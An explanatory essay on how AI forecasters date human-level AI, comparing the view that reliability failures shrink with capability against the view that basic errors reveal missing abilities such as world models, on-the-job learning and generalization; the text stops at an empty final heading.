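# How forecasters weigh AI reliability failures against benchmark progress when dating human-level AI

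## What is being dated, and what counts as a reliability failure

Forecasters of human-level AI estimate when AI systems will match skilled people across cognitive work. Many call such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI), though they define the term differently. Their dates range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because they disagree about how to interpret the mistakes that very capable systems still make.

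On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. He had worked it out with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Inc. Russia reported that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had finished a series of independent technical checks by November 27, and that the proof passed all the main ones. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196* (2026). But AI that can solve difficult mathematics still makes basic logical mistakes and confidently states wrong answers, according to Tom's Guide in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

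### The milestones and their dates

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the date of a milestone called Automated Coder (AC). Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes AC as the point at which a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An AI can make mistakes and still qualify, since human engineers make them too and other copies of the AI can look for them. A kind of coding task that the AI always gets wrong is more serious, because no engineer would remain to do it.

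Each forecaster judges how reliable the coding has to be, and that judgement can change. Early in 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's members, lowered the length of task that an AC must complete with 80% success from three years of skilled human work to one. He made the change after seeing how well Claude Opus 4.6 performed, and it was one of several reasons for an earlier date. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August update raised a related difficulty, which is that AI can speed up human coders enormously and still produce nothing useful without them. Another commenter answered that the handover will be gradual, so the speed-up is a fair proxy for how close AI is to working alone. That answer is reasonable if the share of work that needs a human falls steadily, but weaker if people stay on mainly to catch errors.

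In November the group forecast two harder milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Their dates moved sharply earlier, mainly because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI itself responsible for most of the acceleration. Eli Lifland's median for SAR, the date he thinks is as likely to prove too early as too late, went from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agreed with the direction of the change but put the odds of SAR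 in 2027 at somewhat less than even.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes two levels of AGI below superintelligence. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including the creation of new scientific theories, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI can be a more demanding standard than its name suggests. In an earlier interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg proposed a two-part test. The system must reach human performance on a wide range of cognitive tests, and people who then try to find a task on which it falls below human performance must fail to find one. Under that test, an AI may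 err as often as people do, but a single kind of trivial task that it persistently gets wrong disqualifies it.

In mid-September, Legg was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of Minimal AGI by 2028 and thought it premature to declare AGI achieved, CNA reported in *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls*. By late November he had raised the figure to 65%, which Inc. Russia reported alongside a series of AI-assisted results that included the Riemann proof. Minimal AGI depends on AI's worst performance on ordinary tasks, so the proof, an example of its best performance, is relevant to Legg's milestone only to the extent that the best and worst improve together.

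The forecasting site Metaculus pools the predictions of its users on a question that Anthony (2020) posted as *When will the first general AI system be devised*. To count, a single unified software system must meet four conditions, and they set very different standards of reliability:

- The system must "reliably" pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which, as *When will the first general AI system be devised* puts it, judges ask "interesting and difficult questions" and participants can exchange text, images and audio.
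- It must assemble a complicated model car from instructions written for people, and one successful demonstration is enough.
- It must answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a broad academic benchmark, and 90% on average.
- It must solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that this definition is too strict in requiring the car, because robotics lags behind other abilities and could delay the date until long after AI can do most office work. It also argues that the definition is too loose, because none of the four conditions tests long projects or new scientific insight, and a system could meet them all without being able to do most remote jobs. The Metaculus median was June 2033 in October 2025. A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's August update put it at February 2033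 on September 4, 2026, a shift of only four months in a year when several prominent forecasters moved their dates by years.

| Milestone | Forecaster and month (2026) | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo, April | Median mid-2028 |
| Automated Coder | Lifland, April | Median mid-2030 |
| Automated Coder | Halstead, August | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November | Likely in 2027 |
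| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Lifland and colleagues, November | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Minimal AGI | Legg, November | 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus general AI | Metaculus users, September | Median February 2033 |

The Automated Coder (AC) forecasts were made before the SAR forecast and seem late compared with it. A company that could do without its human researchers could presumably do without its human coders, so an SAR in 2027 implies an AC by then as well. The AI Futures Project said in August that its dates assume development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervening to slow it. A forecaster who expects a pause could therefore accept the dates as estimates of what is technically feasible and still give a later one.

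### How much of the spread comes from definitions

The wording of a question can shift a forecast by decades even when the same people answer. 80,000 Hours describes a 2023 survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues, of thousands of researchers who had published on AI. Asked when AI would outdo humans at every task, they gave a median of 2047 for a 50% chance. Asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they gave only a 20% chance by 2079. These answers are hard to reconcile, because an occupation consists of tasks. The gap may reflect how unsure many respondents were of their dates more than any real distance between the two milestones.

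Forecasts can differ widely even when they use the same definition. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, including the originality of an Einstein or a Mozart, and put it five to ten years away. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of current AI methods, accepted this definition in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026) and concluded that AGI will not come this decade. Hassabis has since moved his estimate to 2028 or 2029, but Tom's Guide reports that he regards continuous learning, memory, reasoning and consistency as unsolved problems that must be solved before AGI arrives. He and Marcus thus agree on much of what is missing but disagree on how long it will take to develop.

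Harder definitions do not always get later dates either. TED-AI has to surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while a system could meet the Metaculus conditions without being able to do most remote jobs. Yet the AI Futures forecasters give TED-AI roughly even odds before 2028, and the Metaculus median is 2033. This is partly because the Metaculus figure dates from September, before the METR estimate that led the AI Futures group to revise its forecast, and partly because the model car task requires robotic skill that TED-AI does not need. The surveyed researchers' median for AI outdoing humans at every task is later still, at 2047, but they answered in 2023, and 80,000 Hours judged that they would probably have given earlier dates by 2025. Old answers and differing definitions account for much of the spread, but they don't explain the gap between Hassabis and Marcus, who share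 a definition. That gap looks like a disagreement about the pace of progress, including how quickly the remaining failures will go away.

### Measuring ability and reliability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. It is saturated when the best systems all score near its ceiling, so that it no longer separates them and evaluators need harder tasks. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new version of METR's tests includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

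Benchmark saturation is a poor guide to reliability. A system that scores 95% still fails one task in twenty, and the score does not show whether it would fail the same tasks on a second run. Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds at tasks it can sometimes do, so a failure counts as a reliability failure if the system succeeds at the same task on other attempts. If it never succeeds, the failure suggests that it lacks the ability. In one of METR's new tests, METR's researchers scored AI evaluations that models had designed and found none of them useful. This suggests that the models could not do the job at all, at least under the test's conditions.

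Two measures separate the cases. Pass@k is the chance that a system succeeds at least once in *k* attempts at a task, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all *k*. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k is *p*^*k*. A benchmark's score on either measure is the average over its tasks.

Suppose agent A always solves the same half of the tasks on a benchmark and never solves the rest, while agent B solves each task half the time.

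| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 50% | 50% |
| Pass@5 (at least one success in five) | 50% | 97% |
| Pass^5 (five successes in five) | 50% | 3% |

For agent B, the chance of five failures in a row is 0.5^5, or about 3%, so the chance of at least one success (pass@5) is about 97%. The chance of five successes in a row (pass^5) is also about 3%. Agent A scores 50% on both measures because repeating a task never changes its result. These two agents are the extreme cases. If attempts are independent, any system that averages 50% on single attempts has a pass@5 between 50% and 97% and a pass^5 between 3% and 50%. A benchmark that allows only one attempt per task can't show where in those ranges a system falls.

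The agents would need different improvements. Agent A has to learn to do the other half of the tasks. Agent B can already do every task some of the time, but to reach a pass^5 of 50% it would have to raise its success rate on each task from 50% to about 87%. Agent B is also far more useful wherever there is an easy and trustworthy way to check results, because its user can discard the failed attempts and keep the successful one. Lean provides such a check for mathematics, which partly explains how AI can prove a famous theorem and still make mistakes on something easy. The system can simply retry a failed proof, but a mistake in an email it has already sent may do much more harm.

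Forecasters most often use the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Length means the time a skilled person needs, so a ten-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works for ten hours. METR estimates the horizon from the AI's success rates on tasks that people have also completed. A system's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon because it succeeds more reliably on shorter tasks. Neither horizon shows whether the system behaves more like agent A or agent B at that length, since either agent could have a 50% success rate on ten-hour tasks.

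A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated system is correct on about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. Such a system can still be unreliable, and its stated confidence may not help a user find the errors. If agent B gave every answer with 50% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the user would not know which half to check. Agent A could be just as well calibrated by stating 100% confidence on the tasks it can do and 0% on the others, and the user could then give those other tasks to a person.

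Forecasters interpret the remaining failures in three ways. The AI Futures forecasters extrapolate from the recent pace of improvement and so in effect expect failures to shrink too. Marcus holds that today's systems still lack abilities that general intelligence requires, including true invention. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), treats dependable performance in real work as a separate quantity that improves more slowly. He points out that the length of tasks OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success inside the company grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied.

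## The case that failures shrink as capability grows

Forecasters who date human-level AI by extrapolating trends accept that today's systems make elementary mistakes. They expect these mistakes to become rarer as capability grows, without a separate breakthrough, and some think AI could transform AI research while still making plenty of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project hold versions of this view. So do Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, and Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

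### Predicted walls that did not appear

In October 2025 many people in the AI industry thought that progress was stalling. Users found AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, too unreliable to use, and the public considered OpenAI's GPT-5 a flop. A popular explanation was that AI would not do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable or could learn continually, as people do. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin recalls this mood and points out that GPT-5 was exactly on the existing trend. People had been predicting since 2022 that AI would hit various walls, but it had not hit any of them.

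Wiblin watches the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) more closely than any other number. The research group Epoch AI builds it from the results of about 40 benchmarks. Individual benchmarks saturate, so tracking a long trend requires putting easy and hard tests on one scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes how the group did this for a similar index of mathematics. Each model has an ability *θ*, and each question has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The predicted chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))). If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance, and a model three units above it has a 95% chance. Epoch AI estimates all these values together from the models' right and wrong answers.

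In this formula, errors on every question become rarer as ability rises, which is what the trend forecasters expect of AI in general. But the formula is built on this relationship, so it can't serve as a test of it. The formula would fit poorly if a weakness persisted while ability rose, and a weakness that none of the benchmarks covered would not affect the index.

The ECI rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, appeared in September 2024, and the ECI has risen two to three times as fast since then. To check that the change was real, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and compared how well each predicted later results. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best on the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon and the mathematics index. Several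 other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact pace is uncertain.

Until November, it was unclear whether progress had sped up again in 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model represented six months of progress in three, but progress returned to the earlier pace with its successor. Wiblin concluded in July that Mythos was probably a one-off gain from training a much larger model, which Todd had also considered in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. The METR estimate that moved the AI Futures dates in November also drew on Anthropic's unreleased models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that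 a one-off gain could still explain the results from the public models alone, but not those from the internal models. Even Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

This record is a good reason to distrust the next prediction that AI progress will hit a wall, but it doesn't show that there is no wall. Christiano was careful on this point in a March 2026 statement that Wiblin quotes. He wrote that AI was at about the 90th percentile of his 2021 timelines, apparently meaning the fast end of what he had expected. He added that strong quantitative signs that transformative AI was not coming soon had disappeared, that forecasters were "flying blind", and that timelines of one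 to four years were consistent with existing trends. He was saying that the trends no longer ruled out early dates, which is a weaker claim than predicting early dates from them.

By November he was more definite, and put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reported that over two months he had also raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating, from 50% to about two thirds, though he had little confidence in the data behind the change.

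### Small errors and sudden usefulness

A steady trend in capability can produce a sudden change in usefulness. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the task 36% of the time (0.98^50). An agent that gets each step right 99.5% of the time completes it 78% of the time (0.995^50). On a test of single steps, the same improvement would raise the score by only 1.5 percentage points.

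The effect on a user can be even larger. Suppose a programmer needs an hour to do a task alone, or half an hour to instruct the agent and check its work, and must do the task alone whenever the agent fails. Delegating to the weaker agent then takes 68 minutes on average, which is worse than not using it. Delegating to the stronger agent takes 43 minutes, so the programmer would use it every day.

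Wiblin explains the change in coding agents in late 2025 in much the same way. In December, tens of thousands of programmers using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model through the Claude Code tool began to report that they could leave it to do substantial projects alone. The programmer Andrej Karpathy, who had dismissed agents in October, reversed his view. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #149* that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said Claude had written every line of the 259 code changes he had made in 30 days. A year earlier, Claude had struggled to write simple commands. Yet as far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress on the supposed blockers, such as continual learning. In his account, companies had trained their models with more data and computing power, and the chance of a mistake at each step had fallen far enough for delegation to save time.

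In April, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for Automated Coder earlier by about a year and a half each, mainly because of this faster progress in coding agents.

METR's measurements of Opus 4.5 only partly fit Wiblin's explanation. If the error rate per step falls to a quarter, an agent can complete tasks about four times as long at any given success rate, so its 50% and 80% horizons should grow by the same factor. METR put the 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, then a record. But the 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The figures were imprecise because METR had few long tasks, but they suggest that the model improved more by learning to do some hard tasks than by making fewer slips across all tasks. Greenblatt similarly thinks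 that a 50% success rate reflects differences between tasks more than random failure on any given task.

### Work that is cheap to check

An agent also becomes more reliable if it can find and undo its mistakes. An agent that errs on 2% of steps but corrects three quarters of its errors in time has an effective error rate of 0.5%. It therefore completes the 50-step task 78% of the time, as often as the better agent, even though it makes more mistakes.

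Greenblatt builds on this possibility in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a spring 2026 essay about software engineering (SWE). On many software tasks, an AI can write a set of tests and then revise its program until it passes them. Several AIs can write tests independently, so that a mistake in one set does less harm. Easy checking also helps during training, because companies can score a model's attempts automatically.

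Greenblatt forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and require few new ideas. He expected a 90% horizon of only hours or days. An AI with such horizons could often complete a project that would take a person years, yet still fail one in ten jobs that would take a person about a day. He had previously expected the 50% horizon on easily checked tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but by spring it seemed to be about 20 times as long. He also thinks growth on such tasks has become faster than exponential, because once an agent can recover from most of its errors, longer tasks are not much harder and each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

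In his own trials, he set AI agents to work on two software projects that would each take people between 3 and 30 person-years. With a little guidance, they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The code was poor, and the agents prioritized badly and tended to stop too early, but repeated revision kept these faults from ruining the projects. On a hard AI research problem where the starting point was already well optimized, however, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments because they were bad at finding good ideas and choosing among them.

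The forecast date depends largely on what share of AI research can tolerate errors in this way. Greenblatt gives the examples of building internal tools to a clear specification and running small experiments on how to prompt a model. But he thinks that little current AI research is so easy to check. Most of it requires expensive experiments or good judgement about what to try and how to interpret the results. If AI improved only on software that is easy to check, companies would speed up moderately and then be held back by something else.

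He nevertheless expects judgement to become less of an obstacle, because much progress in AI comes from fairly unoriginal work. Extremely fast engineers with mediocre judgement could speed it up a great deal, even if people still had to supply the ideas. METR's report supports this part of the argument. Anthropic's staff said that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting them and less by contributing fully autonomously, yet METR estimated that the pace of research had roughly doubled. AI can evidently bring later milestones closer before it is reliable enough to work alone.

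Greenblatt's dates in the spring were later than one might expect from this argument. He gave a 30% chance that by the end of 2028 the leading AI company would be better off firing everyone working on AI research than going back to the AI of 2020. His median for that milestone was early 2031. Since METR's report, Kokotajlo's baseline scenario has put an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, in 2027, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #194*. Mowshowitz thinks forecasters have moved their dates too much in response to the report, partly because they had moved them too little before.

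### Whether the gains carry over

The case for dating human-level AI by trend assumes that progress on work that is easy to check will extend to work that is not. The measured acceleration comes largely from mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI warns that it may not reach far beyond them. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in training. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported a similar warning from METR about Anthropic's index, which covers easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement.

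Greenblatt's observations give this case mixed support. He finds that an AI's good judgement in one field does not transfer well to others, and that it improves much more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks. AI also does far better on tasks it can check for itself than on tasks that only its developers can check during training. That advantage comes from checking during the work, so it would disappear in a job where the AI could not do this. But AI does only somewhat worse on tasks that are hard for anyone to check than on those its developers can check. This could mean that training on checkable tasks helps with other tasks too, or that such training contributes less than people suppose.

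Wiblin says that outsiders still do not know how large the spillovers are, although AI companies may have learned more from their own experiments. If they are large, more of the same training could be enough to bring AI to human level elsewhere, but if they are small, AI could become a superhuman coder and remain mediocre at running a small business. Christiano cites one encouraging sign. On a test built from freelance jobs of about ten hours, the share of AI's work that was acceptable rose from under 2% to around 40% in a year.

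The trend forecasters do not need the gains to reach every kind of work at once. If the gains reach AI research, automated researchers could work on the remaining weaknesses. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano argues that machine learning resembles mathematics, where he says AI made more progress in October than the field had made in the previous decade. He grants that machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing power. In the spring, Greenblatt thought AI was at least several years from matching the best human experts' judgement about which experiments are worth running. The faster pace METR found would shorten that wait if judgement is also improving faster, but METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

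## The case that basic errors reveal a missing ability

Other researchers think the kinds of mistakes an AI makes matter more than how often it makes them. A pupil who can recite the times tables but can't share 12 sweets among three friends needs something other than more recitation. Marcus judges large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, in much the same way. So does Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who founded AMI Labs to develop a different kind of AI. Patel has made similar arguments since 2025, but in November 2026 he stopped concluding from them that human-level AI is far off.

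Such doubts were mainstream not long ago. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a March 2025 report. Of those who responded, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and about 60% doubted that the problem of factual accuracy would soon be solved. They answered before the coding agents and mathematical proofs of the past year. Someone could also agree with the majority about scaling and still expect AGI within a few years, because the survey question didn't cover how soon a new approach might arrive.

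### From one error to a ceiling

Proponents of this argument point to a single error and claim that a system with the general ability would not make it. In Communications of the ACM's *A knockout blow for LLMs* (2025), Marcus uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A person who understands the method for three discs can, with patience, apply it to eight, but leading models failed with eight. Marcus adds that people often fail for lack of memory, which is a weak explanation for a computer's failure.

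Failure on the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzle may reflect occasional mistakes rather than a missing ability. Eight discs take at least 255 moves (2^8 − 1), while three take only seven. A system that got 99.5% of moves right would solve the small puzzle 97% of the time and the large one 28% of the time, even if it understood the method perfectly. Researchers at Apple, whose experiment prompted Marcus's essay, also gave models the method, and the models did no better. So finding the method was not the difficulty, but being given it would not help a model that makes occasional mistakes while carrying it out either. A better test is whether the error rate per move stays constant as the puzzle grows, which would suggest accumulated mistakes, or jumps, which would suggest a missing ability.

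The next step in the argument is that basic errors survive scaling. Elon Musk said that Grok 3 used 15 times the computing power of Grok 2. Marcus wrote in Fortune (2025) that Grok 3 nevertheless gave him a confident account of a Montana earthquake that never happened, and that Karpathy had seen it make occasional mistakes in basic mathematics and spelling. But a kind of error can persist while becoming rarer, and some basic errors have largely gone. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward each, in 88 hours. Supporting this step therefore requires a count of how often each error occurs in successive models, which anecdotes about the newest model can't provide.

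If scaling does not add the general ability, rising benchmark scores must come from something narrower. LeCun defines intelligence as the ability to solve new problems, and etailment's *LLMs sind keine AGI* (2026) uses this definition to argue that benchmarks measure skills, not intelligence. Scores could then keep rising as long as companies found more skills to teach, but progress would level off below human level when they ran out. This conclusion assumes that AI research is not a teachable skill, which Patel now doubts, and that nobody adds the missing ability in the meantime, though Marcus thinks companies have begun to do so.

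### No stable model of the world

Marcus and LeCun both hold that LLMs lack a stable internal model of the world. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said the models have no real representation of a man, a woman or a boat, and so make "boneheaded mistakes" in puzzles about them. He argued that for the same reason nobody can rely on them to obey an instruction such as "don't hallucinate". He repeated the point in December 2025, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). If he is right, models should lose track of people and objects, break rules they can recite, and fail when someone rewords a problem without changing its substance.

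Marcus has long proposed combining neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules. By November 2026 he was saying that every company does this but none wants to admit it, as Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) reported. He meant the harness, the conventional program that carries out a model's requests and controls what information reaches it. In March Anthropic accidentally published the harness of Claude Code, which has more than 500,000 lines. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. Marcus can thus count the gains of 2026 as support for his view. His diagnosis of neural networks has not changed, but he no longer describes the companies as merely scaling them.

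If the code in a modern harness counts as the missing rules, as this defence holds, companies are already supplying them, and their absence is no longer much of a reason to expect human-level AI to arrive late. Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems for businesses, notes that the rules in older expert systems contained a specialist's knowledge, whereas a modern harness handles permissions, tools and memory, and the knowledge of the subject comes from the model. Researchers could test Marcus's claim by keeping one harness fixed and changing the model inside it. If rule-breaking fell sharply with each new model, the networks themselves would be acquiring what he says they lack.

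LeCun has not changed his conclusion. In an April lecture, he called the idea that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). In July he said that LLMs were "completely useless" with real signals such as video and industrial sensor data (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026). He wants to train systems on video and other noisy data so that they can predict the consequences of an action and use those predictions to plan. His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to pursue this approach, so he has a commercial stake in the argument, as do the companies he criticizes.

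The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports that in October LeCun acknowledged that LLMs excel at coding and mathematics, which he attributed to their predictable sequences. For evidence of a gap, he pointed to physical tasks, saying that robots cannot do what a 10-year-old can and that no car drives itself everywhere, though teenagers learn to drive in hours. In a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he had also listed reasoning and planning among the abilities that AI systems still needed. The recent proofs are hard to describe without crediting the systems with some reasoning. A forecaster could accept everything LeCun says about robots and still expect AI to match people at cognitive work soon, unless that work also depends on physical understanding.

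A robot that ran on an LLM and could do chores in unfamiliar homes would be strong evidence against LeCun's view. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Ege Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, expects that during 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Folding laundry would be weaker evidence than general housework, since a company can collect thousands of demonstrations of one chore.

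### No learning on the job

Patel's original complaint was mainly that LLMs don't learn on the job as employees do. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he described trying to use them to tidy transcripts and pick clips for his podcast. He rated them five out of ten, and they never got better. They could learn his preferences during a session but lost them afterwards. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first wrong note and giving the next one written instructions. On this account, the error that reveals a missing ability is one that an AI makes on its first day and still makes six months later, after many corrections.

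Patel gave AI even odds of being able to handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and of learning any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. Kokotajlo replied that he expected such learning by the end of 2028, because automated coders would speed up the research. Greenblatt answered that the difference between AI and people was a matter of degree. He said AI was worse than people at judging its own work and learned less from each attempt, but was improving at both, and that other factors limited it on most useful tasks.

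The problem remained in August 2026. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes agents that still depend on large collections of text notes, and a Claude memory system that could connect a question about fruit flies to the user's job search. Notes might eventually be enough. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel gives the optimists' case that a model that could consult six months of experience at once would not need to change internally. The mechanism matters less to a forecaster than the result. If an agent improved as much over six months in a job as a new employee does, that would refute the claim that today's methods can't produce such learning.

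### Poor generalization

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Patel made this point central to his own argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) by adulthood, while companies train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions, up to about a million times as many.

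Larger models learn more from each example, but Patel argues that size alone cannot close the gap with people. He uses a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to training runs in 2022. It gives a model's prediction error as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. Making N infinite removes only the middle term. With the published exponents (α = 0.34, β = 0.28), that term is about 0.82 times the last one when developers divide their computing power optimally between model size and data. An infinitely large model could therefore reach the same error with a data term 1.82 times as large, and so with about 8.5 times less data. Patel rounds this to ten, far short of the factor of thousands to millions that he thinks separates models from people. The calculation does not apply to a training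 method that follows a different formula.

If models generalize poorly, their errors should cluster wherever companies have little training data or cannot repeat an exercise many times. Patel explains AI's slow progress in operating ordinary software this way. It is easy to check whether an AI has placed an order, but Amazon will not let a thousand agents practise on its checkout page. Companies can build copies of websites, but they can't replay an election or a court case. Tasks specific to one workplace are also hard to train for. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel recalls a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a type of immune cell. An AI researcher said a model could easily learn this. Patel answered that jobs contain hundreds of such tasks, which vary between laboratories and from day to day, and that training a model separately for each would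 not be worthwhile.

Inefficient training can still be worthwhile, as Patel acknowledges, because a company trains a model once and then uses it in billions of sessions. AI may therefore take over common office tasks even if it never generalizes as people do. An unfamiliar video game is a better test of generalization. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on the Steam store by next year. That would refute the claim that AI generalizes poorly if it needed about as many hours as a person, but not if its developers first had it practise on thousands of copies of the game.

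### Why Patel changed his date

In December 2025 Patel expected AGI, which he described as AI that can automate 95% of knowledge work, in "the next decade or two". He found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would figure out how to build AGI. By November 13, 2026, he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Yet his view of current models had barely changed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says they are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

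Patel changed his mind about what AI research requires. The philosopher Toby Ord had observed that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without doing either. He thinks AI research needs such originality even less than that problem did, because companies mainly want whatever makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they can measure both. Automated researchers could then make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and produce systems that learn as generally as people do.

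Cindy Wu, a critic on X, objected that defining a measure that a model cannot exploit is most of the work. Patel suggested several, including how quickly an AI masters a game it has never seen. That would measure the ability he says is missing, but would not show that AI can find a way to produce that ability. His main evidence that it can is the progress in mathematics and METR's report, both of which concern well-specified problems. With his new date, Patel is therefore betting that skill at such problems will be enough for AI to discover a better way of learning.

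### Karpathy's nines

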